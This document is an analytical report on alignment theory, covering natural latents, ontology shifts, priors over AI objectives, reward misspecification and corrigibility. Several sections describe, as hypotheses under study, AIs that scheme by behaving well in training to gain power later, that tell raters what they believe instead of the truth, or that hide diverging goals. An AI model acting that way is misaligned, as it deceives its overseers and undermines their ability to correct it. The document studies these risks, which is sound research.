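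People have faced milder versions of the problem. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends that they go on valuing warmth, now understood as that motion. But someone who instead decided that real warmth had never existed, and stopped caring about it, would be just as consistent. The choice is harder when one concept splits in two, as it would for people who had valued the heat of chillies and the heat of a fire as the same thing.

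Byrnes describes a more dangerous case, in which an AI that has been helpful for seven years reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything has a mind. As it fits its old values to this new view, it stops valuing human lives above the lives of ants.

A reader of the diamond example argued that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand. If an AI learned what a diamond is from experience, it can use the same learning process again after its model of physics changes, and its beliefs about what "diamond" refers to will probably adjust automatically. This is a good reply for today's systems, which learn nearly all their concepts. It explains how the AI could keep its concept of a diamond, but the AI's objective must also continue to refer to that concept.

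Armstrong (2017), in *Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals*, describes an AI whose objective involves a badly defined notion of "human". The AI would still need an accurate concept of humans to function among them. It would improve that concept as it learned, but its objective could remain tied to the badly defined one. Armstrong wondered whether engineers could connect the objective to the accurate concept, but had no method for doing so.

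#### Why natural latents should survive

De Blanc's program searches for the best available translation, which may be a poor one. The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which an exact translation exists. Suppose the agent's objective is U(Λ), where Λ is an exact natural latent over two parts of the world. If the agent's new model makes the same predictions about those parts and has a variable Λ_new that fully explains how they relate, then Λ = f(Λ_new) for some function f. The objective becomes U(f(Λ_new)), which has the same form as de Blanc's translation.

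De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep part of space at a certain temperature and then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. Its old definition of temperature involves the motion of atoms, and its new ontology may not contain atoms. But temperature is part of the natural latent over distant pockets of a gas, so if the new physics meets the theorem's conditions, it still determines the temperature, whatever its fundamental entities are. In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, a 2025 post, Wentworth gives this as a reason for an agent to build its goals on such latents, since they will keep working as it learns.

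Nothing the diamond-maximiser observed depended on carbon atoms being indivisible, so its concept of an indivisible atom had no such protection. The properties that two large pieces of a diamond share, such as hardness and crystal structure, are much closer to a natural latent, and they still hold after the agent learns nuclear physics. Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon also becomes a more definite question. An agent that compares how samples react chemically will group it with ordinary carbon, while one that weighs atoms precisely will separate the two.

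The protection is incomplete because new physics usually changes some predictions, which can break the guarantee, and because f may be too hard to compute. Even when the agent can compute f, the theorem shows only that the old objective can be translated. The agent might still abandon that objective, like the person who stopped caring about warmth.

### The condition that remains

The objections leave a narrower claim about agents that choose by scoring the outcomes their world models predict. Such an agent can want something, directly or under a description, only if its predictions contain information about whether it will get it, in a form its critic can use. The claim covers people when they deliberate, AI systems that combine a world model with a critic, and language models acting as agents, to the extent that they compare options by their predicted results. It does not cover thermostats,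 insects or ingrained habits.

Having a concept of something is necessary for wanting it, but far from sufficient. A doctor can know everything about smallpox without wanting it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that an AI could keep track of what people mean by their concepts without using those concepts in its own objectives. Usama and Chang's experiments suggest that information in a network may have hardly any effect on what the network does.

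The researcher Alex Turner sketched how training might give an AI a lasting desire for diamonds, starting from many small drives, or "shards", that reward strengthens. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that only some of those drives would concern diamonds, and that the AI would not necessarily choose to maximise diamond after reflecting on all of them. Turner replied that his sketch addressed this, since the agent would act to keep its values from drifting and its drives would bargain with one another.

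Theorists need a further assumption about how training selects among the objectives an AI can express before they can say which are likely. For example, an AI that understands honesty has the concepts for both being honest and only seeming honest, so it might want either.

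## How shared concepts could give a prior over objectives

Predicting whether an AI will want to be honest or only to appear honest requires starting from a prior over objectives. Shared concepts might supply the vocabulary for writing those objectives down. Nobody seems to have published such a prior in full, but most of its components exist.

### From concepts to probabilities

The construction has three steps:

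1. List the latents in the agent's world model.
2. Write each candidate objective as an expression in those latents.
3. Give shorter expressions more probability.

The first step draws on Wentworth and Lorell, who compare choosing abstractions to taking books off a shelf stocked by the environment. Different agents therefore choose from much the same small set. The second step follows from the argument that planners score outcomes as their world models describe them. The third comes from work on how much a goal adds to a network that already models the world. The combined prior and the toy calculations that illustrate it are this report's reconstruction, and none of these researchers proposes the prior in this form.

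In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith explains why a goal may require very few extra parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To pursue a concept it already has, a network only needs something that points to the concept, not a second copy of it. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take far more parameters to represent, but a network that has both concepts may need hardly any more to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

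Suppose the network has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Each concept can then have its own label of 50 binary digits, so with an efficient code the average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on the picture of pointers, but it gives a rough scale for the third step, with each extra concept in an objective requiring up to about 50 more bits.

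### Twenty facts and five latents

Imagine a world that consists of 20 yes/no facts. It has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible outcomes. If an objective sorts outcomes into good and bad, there are 2^(2^20) possible objectives, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Suppose an agent describes outcomes using only five yes/no latents, such as whether most of the 20 facts are true. There are 32 possible descriptions, and so 2^32 possible objectives, about 4.3 billion. If the objective can only promote or oppose a single latent, there are ten possible objectives.

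Most of the reduction in the number of possible objectives comes from the limit on length. Even without latents, an agent whose objective could only promote or oppose a single fact would have only 40 possible objectives. The latents determine which objectives count as short. For example, "most of the facts are true" can be expressed with one latent, but requires a long expression using only the individual facts.

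The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Theorists often ignore this problem, since any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length. Carlsmith isn't sure that they can safely ignore it here. If natural latents supplied a language determined by the environment, the choice of which descriptions count as short would be less arbitrary. This is probably the most useful thing shared concepts could contribute to a prior.

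Having the right language still isn't enough. The table groups the objectives by how many of the five latents they depend on, leaving out the two objectives that rate every outcome the same. The last column gives half the probability to objectives that depend on one latent, a quarter to those that depend on two, an eighth to those that depend on three, and a sixteenth each to those that depend on four latents and those that depend on all five.

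| Latents the objective depends on | Number of objectives | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 1 in 17,440 |
| 4 | 322,970 | 1 in 5.2 million |
| 5 | 4,294,642,034 | 1 in 69 billion |

If every objective were equally likely instead, objectives that depend on all five latents would have more than 99.99% of the probability. Even an observer who knew the agent's concepts perfectly would then have almost no idea what its objective was. The shares in the last column are also a choice. Giving each of the five groups an equal share would cut the probability of each one-latent objective from 5% to 2%.

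### What the theorems leave open

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem allows each agent to use latents that aren't natural. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post in an introductory series, gives the example of someone from 500 years ago listening to a physics student reason about voltage and current. We could similarly lack the concepts an advanced AI uses. If it had five latents we shared and 95 we didn't, it would have 200 one-latent objectives, two for each latent, and 190 of them would concern things we have no concept of. A prior that favours the other ten needs a separate reason, such as the fact that people design the tasks and rewards.

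A second gap is that objectives can combine concepts. A network with 2^50 concepts has about 2^99 pairs of them, and no theorem about natural latents implies that agents prefer objectives with few concepts. That preference has to come from how training works. Carlsmith finds one reason for it persuasive, which is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses and so lets the network get more reward.

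The third gap is that an objective that is short in Alice's terms may be very long when translated into Bob's, even though the theorem guarantees that his latents determine her natural latents. Suppose Alice has five yes/no latents. Bob records her first latent, and then only whether each later one matches the one before it. Each set of five determines the other. If Alice wants her fifth latent to be true, her objective depends on only one of her latents but all five of Bob's. With the probabilities in the table, this objective has a probability of 1 in 20 under Alice's list and 1 in 69 billion under Bob's.

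Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", so this example doesn't contradict their claim. Under Eisenstat's stricter conditions, latents match one to one, which would bring the two priors much closer together, but nobody has shown that trained networks meet those conditions.

### How ten mistaken ratings can outweigh the prior

Training provides evidence about which objective an AI has, and this evidence can easily outweigh the prior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly combines a prior over an AI's motivations with a selection process that strengthens the motivations behind rewarded behaviour.

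Suppose an AI completes 1,000 tasks and a person rates each result, making ten mistakes. The candidate objective "the rater approves" matches the reward on all 1,000 tasks, while "the work is good" matches it on 990. Assume that the reward agrees with the objective it tracks 99% of the time and differs from it at random the other 1%.

The 990 episodes where both candidates match the reward don't favour either. In each of the other ten, the observed reward has a probability of 0.99 if it tracks approval and 0.01 if it tracks good work. The evidence therefore favours approval by 99^10 to one, which is about 9 × 10^19 to one, or about 66 bits.

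Few priors could offset that. Even if "the rater approves" needed one more concept than "the work is good", adding 50 bits to its description, approval would still be about 80,000 times as likely. Eight mistakes would be enough to outweigh the extra 50 bits.

The result depends on how noisy the reward is. If the reward departed from its target 10% of the time, ten mistakes would provide only 32 bits of evidence, which is not enough to overcome the 50-bit handicap. But the prior stays fixed as mistakes accumulate, and ten times as many tasks with the same rate of mistakes would provide 317 bits, which is more than enough. The prior matters most where the candidates make the same predictions about reward, because the evidence can't separate them.

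Engineers don't train networks by calculating these probabilities. Carlsmith mentions research by Mingard and colleagues that treats ordinary training as roughly equivalent to Bayesian sampling with a prior that favours simple functions, though he hasn't looked into it in depth. He also doubts that we can ignore the path training takes. If brevity alone determined an AI's goal, and "maximise hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal, an AI trained only to collect gold coins might well end up wanting hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions like this. A better prior would also favour concepts that come up often during training.

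### Honesty, apparent honesty and what seems good

An AI could learn to value honesty or only the appearance of honesty, just as it could learn to value good work or only approval. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* examines the honesty case using a hypothetical chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes a reply, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic scores the proposal. The critic has access to the world model's internal activity and learns from people who reward replies that look helpful, harmless and honest.

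A reply is honest if it matches what the world model represents as true. The world model probably already compares the two, because users react badly to false statements they notice. The critic could use this comparison to give lower scores to replies that don't match. This would predict the reward fairly well, since people penalise the lies they catch.

However, the world model also represents what the user believes, and probably compares the reply with those beliefs too. A critic that uses this second comparison predicts the reward better. For example, if a user rating the reply wrongly thinks that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a correct answer loses reward and a false one earns it. The two comparisons seem about equally complex, so the prior doesn't favour honesty. The post concludes that the critic would drop honesty in favour of saying what the user believes,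 or might never learn honesty at all.

More accurate ratings would weaken the pressure, and some researchers hope AI assistants can help raters spot errors. According to the post, this probably wouldn't be enough, because a more capable AI could learn in great detail what persuades a particular person to give it reward. The post also notes that what a real critic learns may be much messier than either comparison suggests.

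A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's less formal post on natural latents raised a more general version of the problem. "Good" may be a natural concept, but so is "seems superficially good but is actually bad", and a critic could respond to either or to any mixture of the two.

The definition of a natural latent strengthens this objection. If the observables are two raters' verdicts on the same work, and the raters have the same blind spots, then how the work looks to people like them explains why the verdicts agree and can largely be inferred from either one. This makes appearance a better natural latent over the verdicts than quality. Quality might be the better one over a wider set of observables, which for a bridge could include the engineers' calculations, a load test and the state of the structure ten years later. But an AI rewarded only through verdicts has much less reason to connect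 its objective to quality, even if its world model represents quality well.

The same reader suggested that the critic might still learn to rely on "good" first if the network represents that concept much more strongly than the alternatives, because training changes a connection in proportion to the activity that reaches it. The prior would then depend on the strength of a representation instead of the length of an expression. The reader guessed that strength grows with the number of training examples that require the concept, but offered no measurements.

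### Convergence of world models and convergence of critics

The most serious objection to the approach comes from a reader of the post on the chatbot, who wrote that "natural abstraction binds mainly to the Model, not the Critic". A world model learns to predict the environment, so the environment's structure shapes it, and two accurate world models may well end up with similar concepts. But a critic learns to predict reward, so two critics that use identical world models can learn to score outcomes in opposite ways if their developers reward opposite things.

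The objector allowed for two indirect effects. First, the critic largely inherits the world model's concepts, because it has to get its information from the world model. Second, the reward may have a natural structure that the critic can learn. The objector expected little from the second, because a reward is a single number while a sensory input may be a whole image. They saw this as an example of how the world generally constrains beliefs much more tightly than it constrains values.

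Another reader accepted that the critic's dependence on the world model biases its concepts but doesn't determine them, but thought the objection underestimated the effects of both reward and human text. A single reward number can convey a lot over the whole of training, particularly if a capable AI judge calculates it from detailed criteria. Human text has already pushed a language model towards human concepts before it receives any reward.

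Some arithmetic partly supports this reply. A yes/no reward carries at most one bit, far less than an image. But 1,000 rewards can carry up to 1,000 bits, and picking one concept out of 2^50 takes only 50, so rewards can supply enough information. The main problem is that they can't separate two concepts that would earn the same reward in every episode. If mistaken ratings do separate them, they may favour the wrong one.

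The objection seems right about what selects an objective. Agreement between world models can make the list of candidates shorter and easier to understand, but it gives no reason to expect the critic to choose the one people intended. The list is also less reliable if the critic can compute its own features. According to the post on the chatbot, a critic would quite plausibly learn "a messy kludge of patterns" that happen to predict reward. Its author guesses that such an AI, once it became powerful, might fill the universe with something like text conversations that have certain properties. No short expression in human concepts would describe that objective.

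Developers might be able to connect a critic directly to a chosen concept. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests activating the system's representations of the right concept, then strengthening their connections to the critic. Ten mistaken ratings would matter much less, because the developers would no longer rely on reward alone to pick out the concept. They would still have to find or activate the right representation and decide what they wanted.

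Today's language models have no separate actor, world model and critic. They start from human writing, including much human reasoning about what to do. According to the post on the chatbot, this probably explains much of why they are mostly nice. That starting point is therefore itself a prior, and it favours human goals as well as human concepts. How long this prior lasts under heavy reinforcement learning is an open question.

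### Published lists of candidate goals

The prior can be compared with forecasts by people who have thought about specific training methods. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers Agent-3, a hypothetical system that automates AI research. Its developers train it mostly on tasks with automated scoring, such as coding and computer use, and partly on following a written specification for its behaviour. Three forecasters estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in its behaviour. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals. The last two columns of the table apply the reconstructed prior and the evidence from training.

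| Kind of goal | Forecasters' probabilities | Length in shared concepts | Fit with a flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the specification says | 5–40% | Short, since it can point to a document | Fails where raters misapply the document |
| What the developers intended | 15–40% | Short, if the AI has a concept of their intentions | Fails where ratings depart from those intentions |
| An unintended version of either | 40–70% | Varies, but a looser idea of honesty may be no longer than a strict one | Often better than the intended version |
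| Reward itself | 5–50% | Short for an AI that understands its own training | Nearly perfect |
| Things that go with reward, such as knowledge or resources | 50–80% | Often a single concept | Good while the connection holds |
| Anything else | 50–90% | Usually long | Mostly unknown |

The prior does best on the last row. Nearly all possible goals belong there, but most of them need long expressions. Kokotajlo likewise says that few specific ones have a plausible explanation of how an AI would acquire them. Even so, the forecasters gave the row as a whole at least 50%. Some of its goals are short, such as the stock ambitions of AIs in science fiction, which a model could absorb from its training text.

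The prior does little to distinguish between the other rows. Kokotajlo assumes that Agent-3 understands human concepts at least as well as people do, so all three forecasters took shared concepts for granted, yet their probabilities for reward as the goal ranged from 5% to 50%. *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum version of the list, tentatively names people who might argue for each possibility, including the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike for reward. When two goals fit the training equally well, Kokotajlo expects the AI to adopt the goal whose concept is more "salient" or easier to learn, but he calls predicting which one that is more an art than a science.

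A prior that favors short descriptions has more difficulty with mixed goals. All three forecasters gave at least 80% probability to goals that change with the circumstances. For example, Agent-3 might obey the specification where it is explicit and otherwise do whatever earns reward. At 50 bits each, two goals and a condition take about 100 bits more than a single concept. Under the assumptions of the rating example, 16 episodes in which the mixed goal matched the reward and the simpler one didn't would make up the difference, and 16 is a small number in a long course of training.

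Kokotajlo also describes a change that the three steps leave out. Training could keep an AI's goal pointed at "honest" while changing what the AI counts as honest, until it no longer considers a convenient but misleading phrase a lie. The expression for the goal would be as short as before. The AI would still need the ordinary concept to predict accurately what people will call a lie, so it might end up with two versions of honesty, one for prediction and a looser one for its own conduct.

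### Whether the prior is malign

A prior over objectives is malign if much of its probability goes to objectives that would lead a capable AI to deceive people and cause a disaster. One worrying case is a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Many different long-term goals could motivate this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* identifies three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward:

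- seeking reward, or something closely tied to being selected by training;
- scheming for some long-term goal;
- a patchwork of narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

Intended motivations generally do worse than these when the reward is flawed, for the same reason that "the work is good" did worse than "the rater approves". All three kinds of motivation produce much the same behaviour in training, so that behaviour barely helps to tell them apart, and the prior matters a great deal.

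The simplest argument for a malign prior is based on counting: far more goals can motivate scheming than can motivate sincere good behaviour, so a schemer is the more likely result. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this inference. The same kind of counting would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise, because nearly all the functions that fit a set of training examples give arbitrary answers on new ones. The table of five latents shows the problem on a small scale, since the most numerous objectives are also the longest.

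A prior based on length avoids that mistake, but it could still favor a goal that motivates scheming. Carlsmith points out that if almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, training can use whichever one is easiest to point to. In his illustration, the goal that developers specified is concept number 12,634 in the network's internal list, while some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. Written in binary, the pointer to the scheming goal is about seven bits shorter. This advantage is small, about as much as one mistaken rating provides in the earlier example, but it could decide between objectives that fit the training equally well.

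Restricting objectives to shared concepts does little to weaken the counting argument for scheming, since paperclips are a shared concept and an AI that wanted as many as possible would have a strong reason to scheme. Suppose 1,000 objectives are equally short and fit the training perfectly, and 999 of them are long-term goals of this sort. If training is equally likely to produce each one, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. The theorems about natural latents have no bearing on whether training is equally likely to produce each one.

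The prior may not favour schemers. A schemer has to work out when to play along and when to defect, which may take extra parameters that aren't counted in the length of its goal. It may also mistake a test for a real opportunity, in which case developers can train the behaviour away. And if training favours concepts that come up often, as Carlsmith notes, that helps the specified goal and reward as well as goals that lead to scheming. There are no reliable estimates of how large these effects are, so the prior could be malign or fairly benign.

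An AI's objective may also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations change when the AI reflects on them, and says this might be the main cause of what the AI ends up wanting. It also predicts that culture will matter once AIs can remember more and communicate better with one another, much as culture, along with evolution, has strongly shaped human motives.

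## Whether human values and obedience are among the shared concepts

A prior that favours short objectives helps only if an objective that people would accept is short in the AI's concepts. Suppose again that each concept in an objective takes up to 50 bits. If an AI has a single concept that matches what people value, specifying that objective takes about 50 bits, no more than specifying reward. If the AI has to assemble human values from 20 other concepts, the objective takes about 1,000 bits. Under the assumptions of the rating example, making up the difference would take more than 140 episodes in which human values matched the reward and the shorter objective didn't. Each mistaken rating would increase the number of episodes needed.

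### Alignment by default

In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that ordinary training might produce an AI with acceptable objectives even if nobody found a special method for it. A network first learns to predict a lot of data, and so acquires natural abstractions, possibly including human values. Developers then give it a much smaller amount of feedback about good and bad behaviour. If the network already has a concept of human values, the feedback might only have to pick it out, much as a few examples show a child which concept the word "dog" refers to.

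Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of working. He expected the part about concepts to hold up and mostly doubted the feedback, which may match what seems good more closely than what is good.

Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers what happens if the part about concepts fails. By a "delta" he means a small difference in belief that accounts for most of the other disagreements between two people. He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky had called AI thought "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth wrote that if Yudkowsky is right, a 99% probability of doom is entirely reasonable.

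In the simplest version of that story, human concepts have no faithful translation that would fit inside the AI. Wentworth instead expects that in such a world a translation would exist but would be long, so developers would need very high precision to instil it, as with the 1,000-bit objective. The AI would also know that its goals were bound to diverge from human ones, which would give it a reason to hide them. If most human concepts do have short translations, the technical approaches that this story rules out become possible. Wentworth put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at 10–20%.

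### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky's reply to the 2024 essay was less sweeping than what he had written in 2022. He expects the overlap between human and AI concepts to vary with what the concepts are for:

- Concepts that only serve to predict the natural world should overlap noticeably. It wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI.
- Concepts about actions, and about what things allow an agent to do, should overlap less.
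- Reflective concepts should overlap least.

The boundary of a reflective concept depends on the inner workings of the mind that uses it, as well as on facts about the environment. Yudkowsky's main example is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like effort, so it may lack this concept. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. People tend to overlook the dependence on the mind because they project the boundary onto the world, so being easy seems to be a property of a book, like its weight.

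In the discussion that followed, "appealing" is another example of a reflective concept, while "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" are examples of concepts that are not reflective. One participant disputed the marriage example. After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may hold that the couple were never married, and a neighbour that they were. But an outsider can look up both sets of rules, so the disagreement seems to be much more about which rules to apply than about how anybody's mind works.

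Yudkowsky regards human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective. Much of what people want for its own sake involves their own emotions, such as being happy or free from pain, and people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe has to think about itself only if part of the robot is blue.

If he is right, most of the evidence for shared concepts does not cover the ones needed to describe what an AI should pursue. Bird names, colour words and comparisons of networks on captioned photographs are mainly evidence about how minds describe the visible world. An AI could share people's concepts of dogs, gases and electrons and still have no short expression for anything they would want it to pursue.

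*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts differently. It predicts that an advanced AI will keep recognisable concepts of perceptible things such as dogs and tables, but replace human theoretical concepts, much as physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' account of matter. It is therefore more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether an AI would share our concept of electrons. It also discusses concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess. Nobody would sort pieces of wood into pawns and bishops without knowing the game, so there is little reason to expect minds in general to converge on these concepts. A mind that had never met a human might have equally little reason to form concepts of human values.

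An AI that works among people has encountered many of them, though. One participant in the discussion also asked whether two people have the same problem, since one person's idea of being helpful depends on their own brain too. Another participant answered that human brains share an architecture, so people's reflective concepts differ less. That makes it a matter of degree, and nobody in the discussion could say how much difference is too much.

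### Predicting people

A reader of Wentworth's essay gave what seems to be the best argument that an AI will have a concept of human values anyway. Human behaviour depends on what people value, so anything that depends heavily on human behaviour also depends on their values. An efficient way to predict people is to treat them as pursuing goals, and a model that does this will represent the goals fairly explicitly.

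The reader thought, with less confidence, that the AI would also represent what people would come to value after further thought, because this would help it predict what people do. If you watch a young cousin grow up, it helps to have some idea of what the cousin will care about later, and it is easier to predict students' mistakes on a mathematics problem if you know the right answer. People also try to explain what they would want if they were more consistent, and mostly fail. A predictor would do better with a clear idea of what they are trying to express.

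Another participant objected that what people pursue often differs from the values they profess. The reader replied that a good predictor would need both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do.

This argument makes the point about reflective concepts much weaker. When Alice calls something "easy to understand", her meaning depends on her own mind, but whether something is easy for Alice to understand is an ordinary fact about her that anyone can investigate. Wentworth tentatively took a similar view in a reply to Yudkowsky about a year and a half after the original exchange. He thought an AI might well learn the human version of such a concept to predict humans, but would not use it in its own thinking as a human does. Such concepts could still be useful for alignment, he thought, as long as nobody expects the AI to "magically care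 about them".

The argument's main limit is that an AI's own values may not be related to its representation of human values in any way people would like. The reader who proposed the argument saw little reason why they should be by default. A con artist, for example, needs an excellent model of what the victim values, but uses it to exploit the victim.

The representation may also be too crude to serve as an objective. *The pointer resolution problem* points out that a system learns to represent things only as accurately as its training requires. Predicting what people will buy next week doesn't require knowing what they would want after a century of reflection. An AI with such an objective would probably behave well for a while. As it learned more, it would have to extend the concept in one of several ways, and nothing would ensure that it chose the way people would have.

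A critic raised a similar objection at the end of 2025, in response to Wentworth and Lorell's annual research update, *The Plan* (2025). The critic accepted that natural abstractions exist but made an exception for concepts that depend on a mind's architecture, such as love, humour and probably consciousness. How people's values develop as they grow wiser also seems to depend on that architecture, so copying today's human concepts into an AI would not make its values develop as ours would. The critic would instead define the AI's goal indirectly, as roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but doubted that an AI would learn that concept without being taught it.

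This objection applies strongly to an AI that has to settle the distant future by itself, but it matters less for one with limited tasks. Wentworth says he would first want to use a powerful AI for hard science and engineering, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts.

Some people doubt that an AI could be so alien. One commenter argued that an AI that couldn't understand what people want couldn't understand their physics books either, and would have to repeat centuries of experiments before it became dangerous. This argument counts against the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's view, but not against the version in his reply, in which an AI may share our concept of an electron and lack our concept of a good life.

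### Laws as a test case

Laws are a useful comparison because people make them up, but an outsider who wants to predict people still has to learn them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that an observer can't change the law by thinking about it differently, just as they can't make minivans and pickup trucks one kind of vehicle that way.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument that an outsider has to learn the law relies on redundancy. If people mostly agree on what the law is, and the police and courts enforce it fairly consistently, an observer can work it out from any large group of those people. They leave mediation aside because, for something as abstract as a law, mediation depends on many layers of lower-level facts. Redundancy is enough, since any mediator determines any redundant variable. If an alien's model correctly predicts two such groups and fully explains what they have in common, the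 model must therefore contain the information in the law, however strange the alien's mind is.

Human values pass the same test only in part. An observer could learn from any large group of people that humans avoid pain, care about their children and dislike being cheated, so any good observer's model should include those facts. Views on what people owe to strangers or animals differ between groups, so they are not redundant over those groups. An observer would learn how people disagree, but would find no single answer on the disputed points to call "human values". The values that everyone shares may be enough to rule out a catastrophe, but they are not a complete objective for a very powerful AI.

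### Accepting correction

If human values are too complicated or disputed, developers could aim for an AI that lets people correct it, a property called corrigibility. Yudkowsky has hoped that corrigibility might have a simple core that would be the same if aliens were building the AI. He imagines an AI that knows it may make mistakes as it builds a second AI, and asks how the first would want the second to behave. This description is highly reflective because it refers to the AI's reasoning about its own errors.

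In 2025 Wentworth came to suspect that corrigibility itself is not reflective, even if that way of finding it is. There must be some ordinary behaviour that the first AI would want from the second, and we may be able to describe it directly.

Wentworth's candidate comes from the way people pursue subgoals. Someone who cares only about baking one cake doesn't mind if the oven melts afterwards, but a chef baking it for a restaurant does. The chef also avoids using up ingredients that tomorrow's customers may need, and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Wentworth suggests building an AI whose goals are all considerate subgoals like the chef's, with no final goal above them. It would protect whatever is useful for almost any purpose, and make its actions easy for others to predict and check.

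The concept does look natural, since any group of agents with a common project has a use for it. But a critic of the idea pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they work for the same restaurant. A chef who cared only about the restaurant might be willing to inconvenience a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth acknowledges this problem and hopes that the resources useful for nearly every goal are similar enough everywhere to extend the chef's consideration to strangers. Even if they are, an AI that keeps out of people's way would not necessarily let them switch it off.

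### Retargeting the search

Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth lay elsewhere, in whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at anything its builders choose, even when the right concept is available. Wentworth replied that they hardly differed on this, because he doesn't expect training to do it either. He mentioned another technique, which he had set out in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and calls retargeting the search. It has three steps:

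1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve goals.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for ways to achieve the target.

If this worked, the prior over objectives would hardly matter, because developers would set the objective themselves instead of leaving it to training. The objective's length would still matter, because Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing the target in the AI's internal language than finding a ready-made concept, and a short target is much easier to write correctly. He guesses that the user's intention is easier to express than human values. Developers would also have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could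 be fatal.

The theory of natural latents does not yet provide everything the proposal needs. Developers need to know which encoding inside the agent corresponds to the goal they want, and *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* describes finding it as a difficult problem in its own right. According to *The Plan*, natural latents show a lot about which information an agent has to pass around, but much less about how the agent represents it. They may also show which variables belong in a high-level law, such as a gas law, without showing what the law is. At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell still aimed to retarget the search, but they said it was wide open how structure in the world ends up represented inside a network.

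#### Whether there is a search to retarget

The method also assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search that works equally well for any goal. In the discussion of the proposal, a critic contrasted this with the chess program Stockfish, which searches through moves but relies on specialised shortcuts to judge who is likely to win. If its goal were changed to something involving pawns, the shortcuts and stored endgames would be useless. Training favours efficient systems, so it may produce AIs whose search is just as hard to separate from its original purpose.

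Wentworth answered that some shortcuts are useful for many goals. A program looking for a path through a maze can estimate distances by ignoring the walls, and the estimate works for any start and finish. People also seem to have a search process that others can direct toward new goals. His example was a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas.

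These examples show that people can take on new tasks, but the proposal requires more than that. A person can work on an unfamiliar mathematics problem for ten minutes without any change to what they want from life. Another critic thought that no small edit to a brain would make someone devote the rest of their life to one theorem, because a person's values are spread across many habits, drives and principles that would soon regain their influence. Wentworth replied, on a related point, that only the outermost search needs a new target, since the smaller searches inside it serve whatever goal it has. That is a good answer if an AI has an outermost search, but an AI that is more like a person may have no single place to write the goal.

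*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, a small test from 2025, found little sign of a goal representation in a network with 5 million parameters that had learned to play a game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's activity what the agent would gather or make next, but classifiers given only the state of the game did about as well. Pushing the activity in the directions the classifiers had learned did not change what the agent pursued.

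Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent to do one thing, such as hunting cows or placing stone on water, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the specially trained copies. The researcher interprets these weights as adjustable reflexes tied to particular goals, with no sign of general-purpose long-range planning. Results from such a small agent are weak evidence about large ones. The researcher adds that an agent built on a language model may have learned goals about anything its developers might want, because it was trained on so much text.

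### Models that have read what people write

Present systems probably have the relevant concepts, because they learn from human text. That text is full of people praising, blaming, promising and obeying, and a model can't predict it well without tracking what those people care about. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that learning a human language simply means learning its concepts, and describes this as partly correct. For a language model, the worry that "human values" would take thousands of bits to express seems much less serious than it did in 2020.

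Whether the model uses those concepts to guide its own conduct is harder to settle. One participant in the 2024 discussion compared an AI assistant to an alien pretending to be Abraham Lincoln, and argued that Lincoln's kindness is a poor guide to what the alien will do. Another answered that the pretence requires a model of kindness, and that an actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone. They agreed that an actor resembles the character in some situations and not in others, which leaves open what the AI will do in situations unlike anything in its training text.

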